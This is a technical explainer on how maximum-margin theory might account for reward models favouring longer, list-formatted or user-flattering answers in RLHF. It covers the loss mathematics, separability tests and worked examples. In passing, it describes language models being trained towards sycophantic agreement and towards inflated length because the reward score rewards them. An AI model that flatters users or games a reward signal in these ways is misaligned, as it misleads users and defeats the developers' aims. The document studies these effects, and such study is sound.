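# What maximum-margin theory predicts about length, formatting and sycophancy shortcuts in reward models

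## Reward models, shortcuts and the maximum-margin result

A reward model, usually a language model with one extra output layer, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that scores the answer. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards answers that people like. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the reward model learns to score answers from comparisons in which a person or another AI system chose between two answers to the same prompt.

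Many reward models give higher scores to answers that are longer, use lists or agree with the user, even when these features don't make the answer better. One proposed explanation comes from the mathematics of logistic regression. When a model can rank every training comparison correctly, it can usually do so in many ways, and gradient descent, the standard training method, moves towards the maximum-margin solution. That solution can put weight on length, lists or agreement.

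### From comparisons to scores

To collect the data, a developer samples two answers to each prompt from a language model and asks a labeller which is better and by how much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, describes common rating scales, including five-point scales with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale without ties used in Anthropic's early work. Developers usually reduce the rating to a binary label before training, which turns the two answers into a preference pair with one "chosen" and one "rejected". A pair the labeller hesitated over then looks the same as one the labeller was certain about. The chosen answer is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

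An AI model can also do the labelling. For UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, GPT-4 rated several answers to each prompt, and one simple method pairs the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. Lambert reports that academic comparisons find AI labels work about as well as human ones, though the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

A single preference label doesn't record why the labeller chose one answer over another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from the PRISM dataset. The user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions change and that the user should check the latest sources. The labeller chose the second answer.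 It has the right name, which is surely the reason to prefer it, but it is also longer (33 words against two), more polite and more cautious.

To score an answer, the language model first breaks the prompt and answer into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each, called the hidden state. The reward model normally takes the hidden state of the last token in the final layer. That token comes after all the others, so its hidden state can reflect the whole text. The list has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B, an open language model of modest size, and 8,192 in its 70B sibling. The linear output layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. With φ for the hidden state and w for the weights,

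score = w · φ(prompt, answer).

In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The penalty limits the damage from a faulty score but doesn't correct it, so if the score rises with length, training still pushes towards longer answers.

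### The loss, and why it is logistic regression

The usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests between two competitors. It makes the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depend only on the gap between their scores. Call the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score the margin, m. The probability of the observed choice is then σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the Bradley–Terry loss on the pair is

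−log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

When the model scores both answers equally, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. If the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, the loss is 2.13. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, and the theorem below depends on that.

Now put the linear output layer into the formula. The margin is w · φ(chosen) − w · φ(rejected), which equals w · d, where d is the difference vector: the features of the chosen answer minus the features of the rejected answer. The total loss over n pairs is

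L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−w · dᵢ)), summed over i = 1, …, n.

Liu and colleagues call this "a logistic regression on feature differences". Each pair supplies one data point, dᵢ, and all the data points have the same label because the chosen answer always comes first in the subtraction.

The regression has no intercept because a constant added to every score cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Anything that depends on the prompt alone also cancels, so a reward model can learn from such pairs only what separates two answers to the same prompt, not whether some prompts deserve higher scores than others. The basic form of the maximum-margin theorem covers regressions without an intercept.

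Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same logistic loss to the language model, with no separate reward model. It replaces the score with a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the current language model to its probability under a frozen reference model.

### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut, or cue, is a feature that correlates with being preferred in the training pairs but does not make an answer better. A quality feature tracks what makes an answer better, both in the training data and outside it. The term "shortcut" comes from image recognition, where a classifier may identify an object by its usual background. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to reward models. In its example, most of the chosen answers in the training data agree with the user, so the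 reward model learns to score agreement and misranks test pairs in which the better answer does not flatter the user. Held-out pairs from the same source would not reveal the problem, since the cue also predicts the preferred answer there.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, offer example pairs for the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?"

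In the length example, the short answer is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long answer makes the same three points in 41 words, with phrases such as "muscular fortification through resistance training". It also adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, which shows how hard it is to change only an answer's length.

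In the formatting example, one answer names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, while the other gives the same benefits as a numbered list.

In the sycophancy example, the plain answer says that research has shown multiple health benefits, while the sycophantic one opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and praises the user's question as insightful. Flattery is the milder form of sycophancy, and the cue matters more when the user has an opinion. For example, when another of their test questions asks "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", one answer can side with the user and the other can dispute the premise.

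A reader can judge length and formatting from the answer alone, but needs the prompt as well to judge whether the answer agrees with the user. A linear output layer can put weight on agreement only if the hidden state already encodes it.

Cues such as length and sycophancy get into the data because longer answers are often more complete and people like to hear that they are right. Lambert notes that sycophancy tends to reflect labellers' habits that the labelling instructions don't address. He also passes on a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. The imbalance need not be large. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a popular collection for training reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer had list-style structure, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. These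 are aligned pairs, in which the cue favours the chosen answer. The other 34.5% are opposing pairs, in which the cue favours the rejected answer.

The loss has no means of telling a cue from a quality feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, make this explicit by splitting the margin in two:

margin = (quality weights · quality differences) + (cue weights · cue differences).

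Only the part of the margin that comes from quality reflects why the answer was better, but the loss depends on the total margin. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 whether all of it comes from quality or half of it comes from length. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by using a cue such as length. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on the data and on which solution training reaches.

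### The maximum-margin theorem

Training pairs are separable if some setting of the weights w ranks all of them correctly, so that w · dᵢ is positive for every pair. Whether real preference pairs are separable is still open. If they are, doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair. Because the weights can be doubled again indefinitely, no finite weights minimize the loss, and they grow without limit as training continues.

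Only the direction of the weights matters for ranking, since doubling them all changes no ranking. When the pairs are separable and the hidden state has more entries than there are pairs, infinitely many directions rank every pair correctly. Vardi (2022) points out in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that some of these directions work well on new data and others do not. The loss approaches zero along all of them, so which one the model learns depends on the training method. The method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well is called its implicit bias.

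For gradient descent on separable data, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the direction exactly. Let ŵ be the smallest set of weights that gives every pair a margin of at least one:

ŵ = the w that minimizes ‖w‖², subject to w · dᵢ ≥ 1 for every pair i.

This is the maximum-margin solution, which statisticians also know as the hard-margin support vector machine. The theorem describes the weights after t steps as

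w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The weights grow without bound, the remainder becomes negligible next to them, and their direction tends to that of ŵ. The starting point makes no difference to the limit, and neither does the step size, provided it is small enough. The loss need not be exactly logistic either, as long as it falls off exponentially for large margins.

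The weights approach the maximum-margin direction because the pairs with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of every pair's difference vector to the weights. For a pair with margin m, that multiple is proportional to σ(−m), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. If two pairs have margins of 1 and 2, the first pair's multiple is about twice the second's. If the weights grow fivefold, the margins become 5 and 10, and the ratio rises to about 150. At margins of 10 and 20, it is about 22,000. Late in training, practically all of the gradient therefore comes from the pairs with the smallest margins, the "support vectors", and the weights become a sum of those pairs' difference vectors. If another pair's margin becomes the smallest, that pair dominates the gradient and training raises its margin again. The weights therefore settle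 into the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given size. Their size grows logarithmically for a similar reason. When the smallest margins are near log t after t steps, each step adds an amount of order 1/t, and the sum of these steps grows like log t.

Something like this concentration appears in language models. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, approximate DPO near its starting point by logistic regression on differences of gradients, so that the same theorem applies. They then track how much gradient weight each pair accumulates in actual training. On 1,000 pairs with GPT-2, a small early language model, the top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the total at first and 40–44% after 1,000 passes through the data. This follows the predicted trend but is still some way short of the limit. Reward models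 usually get only one pass, and the theorem itself implies that concentration is slow.

In the simplest case, a reward model has one quality feature and one worthless cue, such as length or flattery, and every chosen answer is ahead of the rejected one by one unit on both, so every difference vector is (1, 1). Weights of (1, 0) use quality alone and give every pair a margin of one, with a norm of 1. Weights of (½, ½) give the same margins with a norm of about 0.71. The maximum-margin solution is the one with the smaller norm, so it puts half its weight on the cue. Large margins come with guarantees of accuracy on new data, but only on data from the same source, and a cue that holds throughout that source is a good predictor there.

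### The question, and how to go about it

Real data contain opposing pairs and real training stops early, whereas the maximum-margin result assumes separable pairs and long training. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses DPO-style training and finds that reliance on shortcut cues would remain even with unlimited data from the same distribution. A cue can gain weight because it predicts the label on average, or because it is correlated with a quality feature and receives some of the weight due to that feature. Neither route requires separable pairs or long training. A reward model's preference for long answers is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the maximum-margin theory.

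Maximum-margin theory explains a shortcut in a reward model only if the weight on length, formatting or agreement comes from the drift towards the maximum-margin solution and would not be there anyway. The first step is to check whether the training pairs are separable, because the theorem does not apply as stated if they are not. If they are, the next step is to compute how much weight the maximum-margin solution gives the cue, and then to correct that figure for the training time, optimizer and architecture of a real reward model. Other causes can produce the same weight, so they have to be ruled out before a correct prediction is good evidence for the theory. The prediction can then be compared with measurements on trained models, for length and formatting and separately for agreement with the user. The choice of remedy comes last, because a change to the loss, the training pairs or the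 finished score will help only if it acts on the actual cause.

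## Checking whether the preference pairs can be separated

The maximum-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies only to separable pairs, and whether pairs are separable depends on the model as well as the data. A linear output layer on a language model's fixed features may be unable to rank 80,000 pairs correctly, even when the same model could do so if training changed all its parameters. It helps to start with the most flexible possible model and then add the restrictions of a real one.

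### One free score per answer

A reward model could be just a lookup table, with a separate score for every answer. If each answer appears in only one pair, the table can give every chosen answer a score of 1 and every rejected answer a score of 0. Every margin is then 1, so the pairs would be separable even if the labels were random.

Preference pairs can't be separated if they form a cycle. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three margins add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or negative. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that no model that gives each answer a single score can fully capture such a cycle. Two labellers who disagree about the same pair create the shortest cycle, with A over B and B over A.

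Ford showed in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist exactly when the answers cannot be split into two groups where one group won every comparison between them. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, check this condition with a graph that has an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. If following the arrows can take you from any answer to any other, the best-fitting scores are finite. If the graph has no cycles, some set of scores ranks every pair correctly. If it has cycles but some answers cannot be reached from others, the pairs are only partly separable.

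Preference datasets rarely compare answers to different prompts, so the graph splits into many small, disconnected pieces. With one pair per prompt, each piece is a single arrow and can't contain a cycle. Pairs built from ratings, as in UltraFeedback, can't form a cycle either if each answer has only one rating, because the preferred answer in every pair has the higher rating.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, make a related argument about DPO. They write each pair as a row of numbers, with one column for every possible prompt and answer combination. The row has +1 in the chosen answer's column, −1 in the rejected answer's and 0 elsewhere. Since there are vastly more columns than rows, the matrix is rank-deficient, and many different sets of scores give exactly the same margins and the same loss.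 Some of them favour answers that appear nowhere in the data. In their smallest example, a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory labels, A over B and B over A. The DPO loss is at its minimum both when the language model gives A and B a probability of one half each and when it always gives the third answer, which does not appear in any comparison.

Rank deficiency means that the best solution is not unique, but it does not guarantee that the pairs are separable. The two contradictory labels in the example have infinitely many best solutions and still cannot be separated. The pairs are separable if no row is a linear combination of the others, as when every answer appears only once, because some set of scores then produces any chosen margins.

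A lookup table can't learn a length shortcut because it has no feature for length, and changing one answer's score doesn't change any other's. Shortcuts require features that many answers share, so it is more informative to check whether a model with such features can separate the pairs.

### A linear output layer on frozen features

Now suppose the language model stays fixed and training changes only the output layer. There are n pairs, and the hidden state has d entries. The difference vector of pair i is still dᵢ. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in pair i reverses the sign of dᵢ, and the n pairs can be labeled in 2ⁿ ways.

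Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of these labellings are separable. He assumed that the vectors are in "general position", which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. The count is then

C(n, d) = 2 × Σ (n−1 choose k), summed over k = 0, …, d − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one vector at a time. Any separable labelling of the first n vectors remains separable with at least one label for the new vector. Both labels work if some separating weights give the new vector a margin of exactly zero, since a tiny shift of the weights can then put it on either side. Requiring a zero margin removes one dimension, so the number of separable labellings of n vectors in d dimensions, C(n, d), satisfies C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1). The same rule generates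 Pascal's triangle, which is why the count contains binomial coefficients.

Dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives the probability that random labels are separable. It equals the probability of fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If there are no more pairs than features, separation is certain. At n = 2d the probability is exactly one half, by symmetry, and for large d it drops sharply around that point. LLaMA 7B has d = 4,096, which makes the probability about 98% for 8,000 pairs, 50% for 8,192 and 1% for 8,400. For 80,000 pairs, the coin would have to come up heads fewer than 4,096 times in 79,999 tosses, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^17,000.

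So an output layer of this size has no hope of memorizing 80,000 random labels. Real labels aren't random, however, and the better the features predict them, the more pairs stay separable. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, worked out how many, for normally distributed features and labels that follow a logistic model. For preference pairs, their signal strength γ is the standard deviation of the true score gap between two answers. In large samples the pairs are almost certainly separable if d/n is above the threshold

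h(γ) = min over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²]

and almost certainly not separable if d/n is below it. Here V is the true score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, divided by γ. It is negative when the labeller picked the answer with the lower true score. Z is an independent standard normal variable, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

With no signal, h is ½, which matches Cover's result of two pairs per feature. As the signal grows, h falls towards zero. Candès and Sur simulated 50 datasets of 4,000 points for each combination of settings, and the data stopped being separable almost exactly at the formula's threshold. The formula is the same with or without an intercept, so it also applies to reward models, which have none.

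Suppose the best possible linear rule would predict 75% of fresh preference labels. The formula then gives a threshold of about 2.7 pairs per feature, or roughly 11,000 pairs for d = 4,096. A set of 80,000 pairs has almost 20 pairs per feature, so the best linear rule would have to predict about 97% of fresh labels for the set to be separable. Hidden states aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide, but the gap between 75% and 97% is large.

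### Fine-tuning the whole model

Developers usually train the language model's own parameters as well as the output layer. Near the starting point, each margin changes roughly linearly with small changes in the parameters, which is the approximation Sasaki and Sato used for DPO. In that approximation every parameter acts as a feature, so a model with 7 billion parameters has 87,500 features for each of 80,000 pairs, far more than the output layer alone provides.

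With that many features, the difference vectors are normally linearly independent, so the equations w · dᵢ = 1 have a solution however the pairs are labelled. In *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021) study two classes that overlap, so that even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on new examples. When the features far outnumber the examples, the training set is still separable with high probability. A mislabelled preference pair may have a feature that no other pair shares, such as an odd phrase in the chosen answer, and a flexible reward model can use that feature to fit the wrong label.

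Reward models seem to memorize their training pairs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that when models were trained on human preference data for three epochs, or passes through the data, the loss dropped sharply after each pass. In much longer runs, the models memorized every pair. Some experiments in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used only the pairs with the strongest preferences, and the training loss quickly fell to zero. With soft labels, which replace the 0 or 1 with a probability, the loss could not reach zero. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model of the same name, also describes "high memorisation" and says that performance collapsed when the reward model saw the same data a second time.

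Published accuracies usually come from held-out pairs, so they can give the wrong impression of whether the training pairs can be separated. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, validation accuracy fell from 65% after one pass to 63% after three on the PRISM dataset, and from 72% to 69% on the COMMUNITY dataset. The training loss indicates that the pairs were closer to separable than these accuracies might suggest.

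### Noisy labels, and the sample against the distribution

Human preference labels are noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time on one validation set. *TaP* (2025) found agreement close to 80% on 300 samples. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without AI tools relabelled a set of human-verified pairs and matched the original label on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones. Agreement was only 56.0% in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive.

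People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. Some of the noise therefore comes from labellers' own inconsistency rather than differences in taste, and grouping labellers with similar views wouldn't remove it.

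Agreement rates limit how predictable the labels can be. If each labeller independently picks the more popular answer with probability q, two labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 68% of the time, q is 80%, so no model can predict more than 80% of fresh labels. If q varies from pair to pair, the limit is lower. Separating 80,000 pairs using 4,096 frozen features would require labels that are 97% predictable, so labellers would have to agree at least 94% of the time. None of the human agreement rates is near that. The theorem's premise therefore almost certainly fails for a linear output layer on a human-labelled dataset of this size.

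AI-labelled pairs may be easier to separate. In *TaP*, AI labellers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. More consistent labels remove one obstacle to separation, but a linear rule may still fail to predict them, so AI-labelled datasets are worth testing separately.

Label noise is much less of an obstacle to a fully fine-tuned model, because most datasets have only one label per pair, so no pair has conflicting labels. If 75% of labellers would prefer A to B, the pair is always separable with one label, but three labels have only a 44% chance of all agreeing, and ten labels a 6% chance. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) proves more generally that, when each item's score is free and the comparisons connect all the items, the probability that finite best-fitting scores exist tends to 1 as the number of judgements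 per pair grows.

A finite sample can be separable even when the distribution it comes from is not. In the distribution, both labels occur with some probability for the same pair, so the best margin is finite. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that with unlimited data, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss matches the preference probabilities as closely as the model can. If the model can match them exactly, a 75% preference gives a margin of log 3, or about 1.10. If the sample contains only one label for that pair, a flexible model can keep lowering its loss by increasing the margin past 1.10 without limit.

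The drift towards the maximum-margin solution is thus an effect of the finite sample, whereas a cue's weight at the population optimum, if it has any, is not. The population optimum is the set of weights that minimizes the loss over the whole distribution.

### When only some of the pairs are separable

Real datasets may contain many pairs that a large model can fit and a few that contradict each other. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues doesn't cover this case, but *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) describes what gradient descent does with any dataset.

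The preference pairs fall into two groups. A pair is separable if some set of weights gives it a positive margin without giving any other pair a negative one. The remaining pairs conflict, so any weights that rank one of them correctly must rank another wrongly. The loss on the conflicting pairs has a finite optimum, and gradient descent converges to it. The weights also keep growing, at a rate of log t after t steps, in a direction that leaves the margins of the conflicting pairs unchanged. Among such directions, gradient descent converges to the one with the largest margin on the separable pairs.

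In the earlier example, the maximum-margin solution gave quality and a worthless cue equal weight. Suppose that cue is length, and add four pairs of equally good answers in which the longer answer won three times and the shorter one once. Their difference vectors are (0, 1) three times and (0, −1) once. Because these pairs conflict, the weight on length can't grow without limit. It settles at log 3, about 1.10, where the model gives the longer of two equally good answers a 3 in 4 chance of winning. The weight on quality still grows without limit, so length's share of the total weight shrinks toward zero, whereas it was half in the earlier example.

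The weights may take a very long time to approach their limiting direction. The squared distance between their direction and that limit shrinks only in proportion to log log t / log t, and log t is only about 7 after a thousand steps. A model that stops training there could still have a noticeable length bias, but most of it would come from longer answers winning three times out of four, which any logistic regression would pick up.

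In the setting Candès and Sur studied, where features are normally distributed, the pairs are with probability one either all separable or all in conflict, so mixed cases like this don't arise. If the pairs are all in conflict, gradient descent converges to finite weights, with no maximum-margin drift. A mixed case requires exact contradictions, such as the same two answers with opposite labels, or coarse features that take the same values in many pairs. In a fully fine-tuned model, opposite labels on the same two answers are the more likely cause. The contradictory pairs then keep finite margins while the rest can remain separable.

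### Checks on a real dataset

For a linear output layer, a linear program gives a definite answer. Run the language model once over all the answers, compute the difference vectors, and solve

maximize m, subject to w · dᵢ ≥ m for every pair and −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every weight.

If the largest possible m is positive, the pairs are separable. If it is zero, the full set is not separable, but some of the pairs may be. The version that Candès and Sur used in their simulations tests for this by maximizing the sum of the margins, requiring only that none is negative. A positive sum means that at least some pairs are separable, and a sum of zero means that all the pairs conflict. Rescaling the features doesn't change the result of either test, although it changes the maximum-margin solution.

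Repeating the test with the chosen and rejected answers swapped at random is a useful check. With 5,000 pairs and 4,096 features, Cover's count implies that random labels would be separable too, so a positive result on the real labels would only reflect the small number of pairs. The result also depends on where the features come from. Hidden states from the original language model show whether an output layer could separate the pairs by itself. Hidden states from a finished reward model have already adapted to the labels, so they may make the pairs separable even if the original ones didn't.

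For a fully fine-tuned model there is no such program, and the practical test is to train for several passes and then measure accuracy on all the training pairs with the final weights. A running average from the first pass is unsuitable because it scores each pair before the model has trained on it, which makes it a held-out accuracy. If accuracy reaches 100%, the model can separate the pairs. A total loss below 0.69 also means that every pair is ranked correctly, because a single wrongly ranked pair contributes at least that much. For 80,000 pairs, that is an average loss below about 0.000009. An accuracy that stalls at 99% is harder to interpret, since the cause could be contradictory labels or just a poor learning rate.

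Even if a reward model can separate the pairs with enough training, its accuracy may be lower when the developer stops. Many reward models train for a single pass over the data, and a model that could separate the pairs after ten passes may be far from doing so after one.

Contradictory labels are the easiest problem to check for, and the check needs no model. The first step is to find prompts where the same two answers appear with opposite labels, ignoring trivial differences such as spacing. The second is to look for longer cycles by treating each label as an arrow between two answers to the same prompt, as Butler and Whelan do for sports teams. A single cycle means that no reward model of any size can rank every pair correctly. If each answer appears in only one pair, the dataset can't contain a cycle however noisy its labels are, so the only way to expose the noise is to have people relabel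 some of the pairs.

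## Working out how much weight the maximum-margin solution gives a cue

If the training pairs are separable, the maximum-margin solution is unique, so each feature has a definite weight. The weight on length depends on how much the answers differ in length, how many pairs oppose the length cue and how easily the model can memorize those pairs. An example small enough to solve by hand shows exactly how these factors trade off.

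### A worked example

Suppose every chosen answer is one unit better in quality than the rejected one. In the aligned pairs it is also B units longer, so their difference vector is (1, B). In k opposing pairs it is B units shorter, so the vector is (1, −B). Each opposing pair also has a feature of size m that no other pair shares, such as an odd phrase.

Let a be the weight on quality, b the weight on length and c the weight on each private feature. The maximum-margin solution minimizes a² + b² + kc², subject to

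a + Bb ≥ 1 for the aligned pairs,
a − Bb + mc ≥ 1 for the opposing pairs.

At the minimum, both margins are exactly 1. Let s = Bb be the part of an aligned pair's margin that comes from length. Quality supplies the rest, so a = 1 − s. In an opposing pair, quality contributes 1 − s and length takes away s, so the private feature has to make up 2s, which requires c = 2s/m. The squared size of the weights is then

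(1 − s)² + s²/B² + 4ks²/m².

The first term is the cost of using quality, the second the cost of using length, and the third the cost of memorizing the k pairs that length gets wrong. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = 1 / (1 + 1/B² + 4k/m²).

If B = 3 and there are no opposing pairs, length supplies 90% of the margin. Adding one opposing pair with no private feature makes the two constraints a + 3b ≥ 1 and a − 3b ≥ 1, which together give a ≥ 1. The minimum-norm solution is then a = 1 and b = 0, so a single opposing pair removes the length bias completely, however many aligned pairs there are.

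If that opposing pair has a private feature of size 6, the bias returns. The weights are 2/11 on quality, 3/11 on length and 3/11 on the private feature, and length's share is 9/11, or 82%. The opposing pair has a margin of 2/11 − 9/11 + 18/11 = 1, so the model ranks it correctly. New opposing pairs lack that private feature, so their margin is 2/11 − 9/11 = −7/11, and the model prefers the longer, worse answer despite its perfect training accuracy.

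A reward model that used only quality would also have ranked every pair correctly, old and new, but its weights would have a squared size of 1, compared with 2/11 for the solution above. When both sets of weights are scaled to the same size, the solution above has margins about 2.3 times as wide, so gradient descent drifts towards it.

### What changes the share

With B = 3, length's share varies as follows:

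| Opposing pairs (k) | m = 2 | m = 6 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 47% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 24% | 69% | 84% |
| 8 | 11% | 50% | 75% |
| 32 | 3% | 21% | 50% |

Above 50%, the model misranks new opposing pairs. With m = 6, quality outweighs the cue only when there are more than eight opposing pairs, and with m = 12 only when there are more than 32. Doubling the size of the private features quadruples the number of opposing pairs the model can fit before quality outweighs the cue.

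Length wins only if the cue is large, the opposing pairs are few, and the model has room to memorize them. If B is below 1, length stays under half even with no opposing pairs. A cue is large if the hidden state changes a lot along that direction when the answer gets longer, so its size is measured on the scale of the model's own features, not in words. The developer doesn't choose this scale, because it comes from the language model's earlier training.

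Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that private features, which are specific to each example, have the same effect in classification. In their model, a "core" feature tracks the label, and a larger "spurious" feature agrees with the label only most of the time. The classifier uses only the core feature when there are no private features. With private features, it still fits all the training data, but its predictions on new examples almost always follow the spurious feature. The theorem covers any spurious feature that agrees with more than 50.1% of the training labels, provided its scale is large enough.

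Pairs whose responses are equally long also reduce the cue's weight. Length contributes nothing to their margins, so their private features have to make up a shortfall of s instead of 2s. The penalty is proportional to the square of the shortfall, so each such pair adds 1/m² to the formula's denominator, while an opposing pair adds 4/m². Four pairs of equal length therefore reduce the weight as much as one opposing pair. In real data, where length differences vary continuously, many of the aligned pairs will also reduce it somewhat.

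The number of aligned pairs doesn't appear in the formula because they have no private features in the example. That is unrealistic, since a model that can memorize opposing pairs can presumably memorize aligned ones as well. If all the pairs have private features of size m, with A aligned pairs, k opposing pairs and n in total, the same calculation gives

quality's contribution ÷ length's contribution = (n/B² + 4Ak/m²) / (A − k).

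When A is much larger than k, this reduces to the earlier result. When A equals k, length gets no weight at all.

The imbalance now matters. If 65.5% of 80,000 pairs were aligned, as with lists in the Skywork sample, and B were 3, the list cue would outweigh quality only if m were above about 600, meaning that the private features were 600 times as large as the quality difference. A ratio that large may be realistic, because a fine-tuned model has billions of parameters in which two answers can differ, and the quality difference may be a tiny part of the total. As m grew further, the cue's share would level off at 74%.

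At that extreme, memorizing adds almost nothing to the weight norm, and the maximum-margin solution points in nearly the same direction as the unweighted sum of all the difference vectors. The cue's weight then just reflects how often it goes with the chosen answer, which makes a margin-based prediction hard to distinguish from one based on simple averaging.

### A theorem with random noise

Real private features are not as tidy as one labelled oddity per pair. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a version in which the model memorizes with random noise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut z equals the label with probability ρ and is its opposite otherwise. Each input has d features:

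x = (Bz, y, δ),

where δ consists of d − 2 independent standard normal numbers. The second feature, which they call stable, is the label itself. A classifier could therefore be perfect with that feature alone, and the shortcut adds no information.

Multiplying an input by its label gives (Byz, 1, yδ), where yz is +1 for aligned examples and −1 for the rest. Swapping the first two entries gives a difference vector from the worked example, with the noise vector in place of the private feature. The noise vector's length is about √d, so m² is roughly d.

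Their Theorem 1 concerns the maximum-margin solution on n training examples, k of which have a shortcut that contradicts the label. For some constants C₁ and C₂ and large enough n, suppose that

- k is less than n/10,
- d is at least C₁ k log(3n), and
- B is greater than C₂ √(d/k).

Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut contributes more to the predictions than the stable feature does. On new examples where the shortcut contradicts the label, accuracy is at most 50%. The conditions are the same three as in the worked example: few exceptions, room to memorize them and a large cue.

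The proof compares two minimum-norm problems, one restricted to weights that favour the stable feature and the other to weights that favour the shortcut. If the second has the smaller minimum, the maximum-margin solution must favour the shortcut.

Puli and colleagues bound the second minimum from above by constructing a candidate that ignores the stable feature and uses the shortcut for most of the data. Its noise weights are a multiple of the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each exception's own noise vector is part of that sum, so its margin rises in proportion to d. For any other example, the noise terms are unrelated and mostly cancel, so its margin changes by an amount that grows only like √d. With enough dimensions, the candidate can correct the exceptions while barely changing the other margins. Its squared size is about 1/B² + 4k/d, the same two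 terms as in the worked example. They then use a duality argument to bound the other minimum from below.

Apart from small corrections, the proof puts the shortcut solution's squared size below 6k/d and the stable solution's above 6.7k/d. These bounds are so close that keeping the corrections smaller than the gap takes a very large number of dimensions. The constants in the appendix make C₁ more than five million. With 1,000 examples and 100 exceptions, the theorem would require over four billion dimensions and a shortcut more than 4,000 times as large as the stable feature.

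Puli and colleagues emphasize a corollary in which the shortcut wins even though the model has fewer features than training examples. With these constants, the corollary guarantees this only for datasets of more than 100 million examples, just one of which is an exception. These conditions are sufficient, and the worked example suggests that a shortcut can win under much milder ones. Still, the theorem proves that the effect exists but gives little information about datasets of ordinary size.

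Puli and colleagues ran their experiment on a far smaller scale, training a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features, B = 10 and a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time. They tested it on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut matched only 10% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed below 40% on the test data, even after 50,000 passes. Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it didn't.

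This doesn't quite match the maximum-margin solution. With k = 100 and m² = 298, the first formula gives the shortcut a share of 43%, so the stable feature should get a slightly larger share. The formula also assumes that the private features don't overlap, but a thousand noise vectors in 298 dimensions overlap a great deal. Memorizing therefore takes a larger weight norm, which should lower the shortcut's share further.

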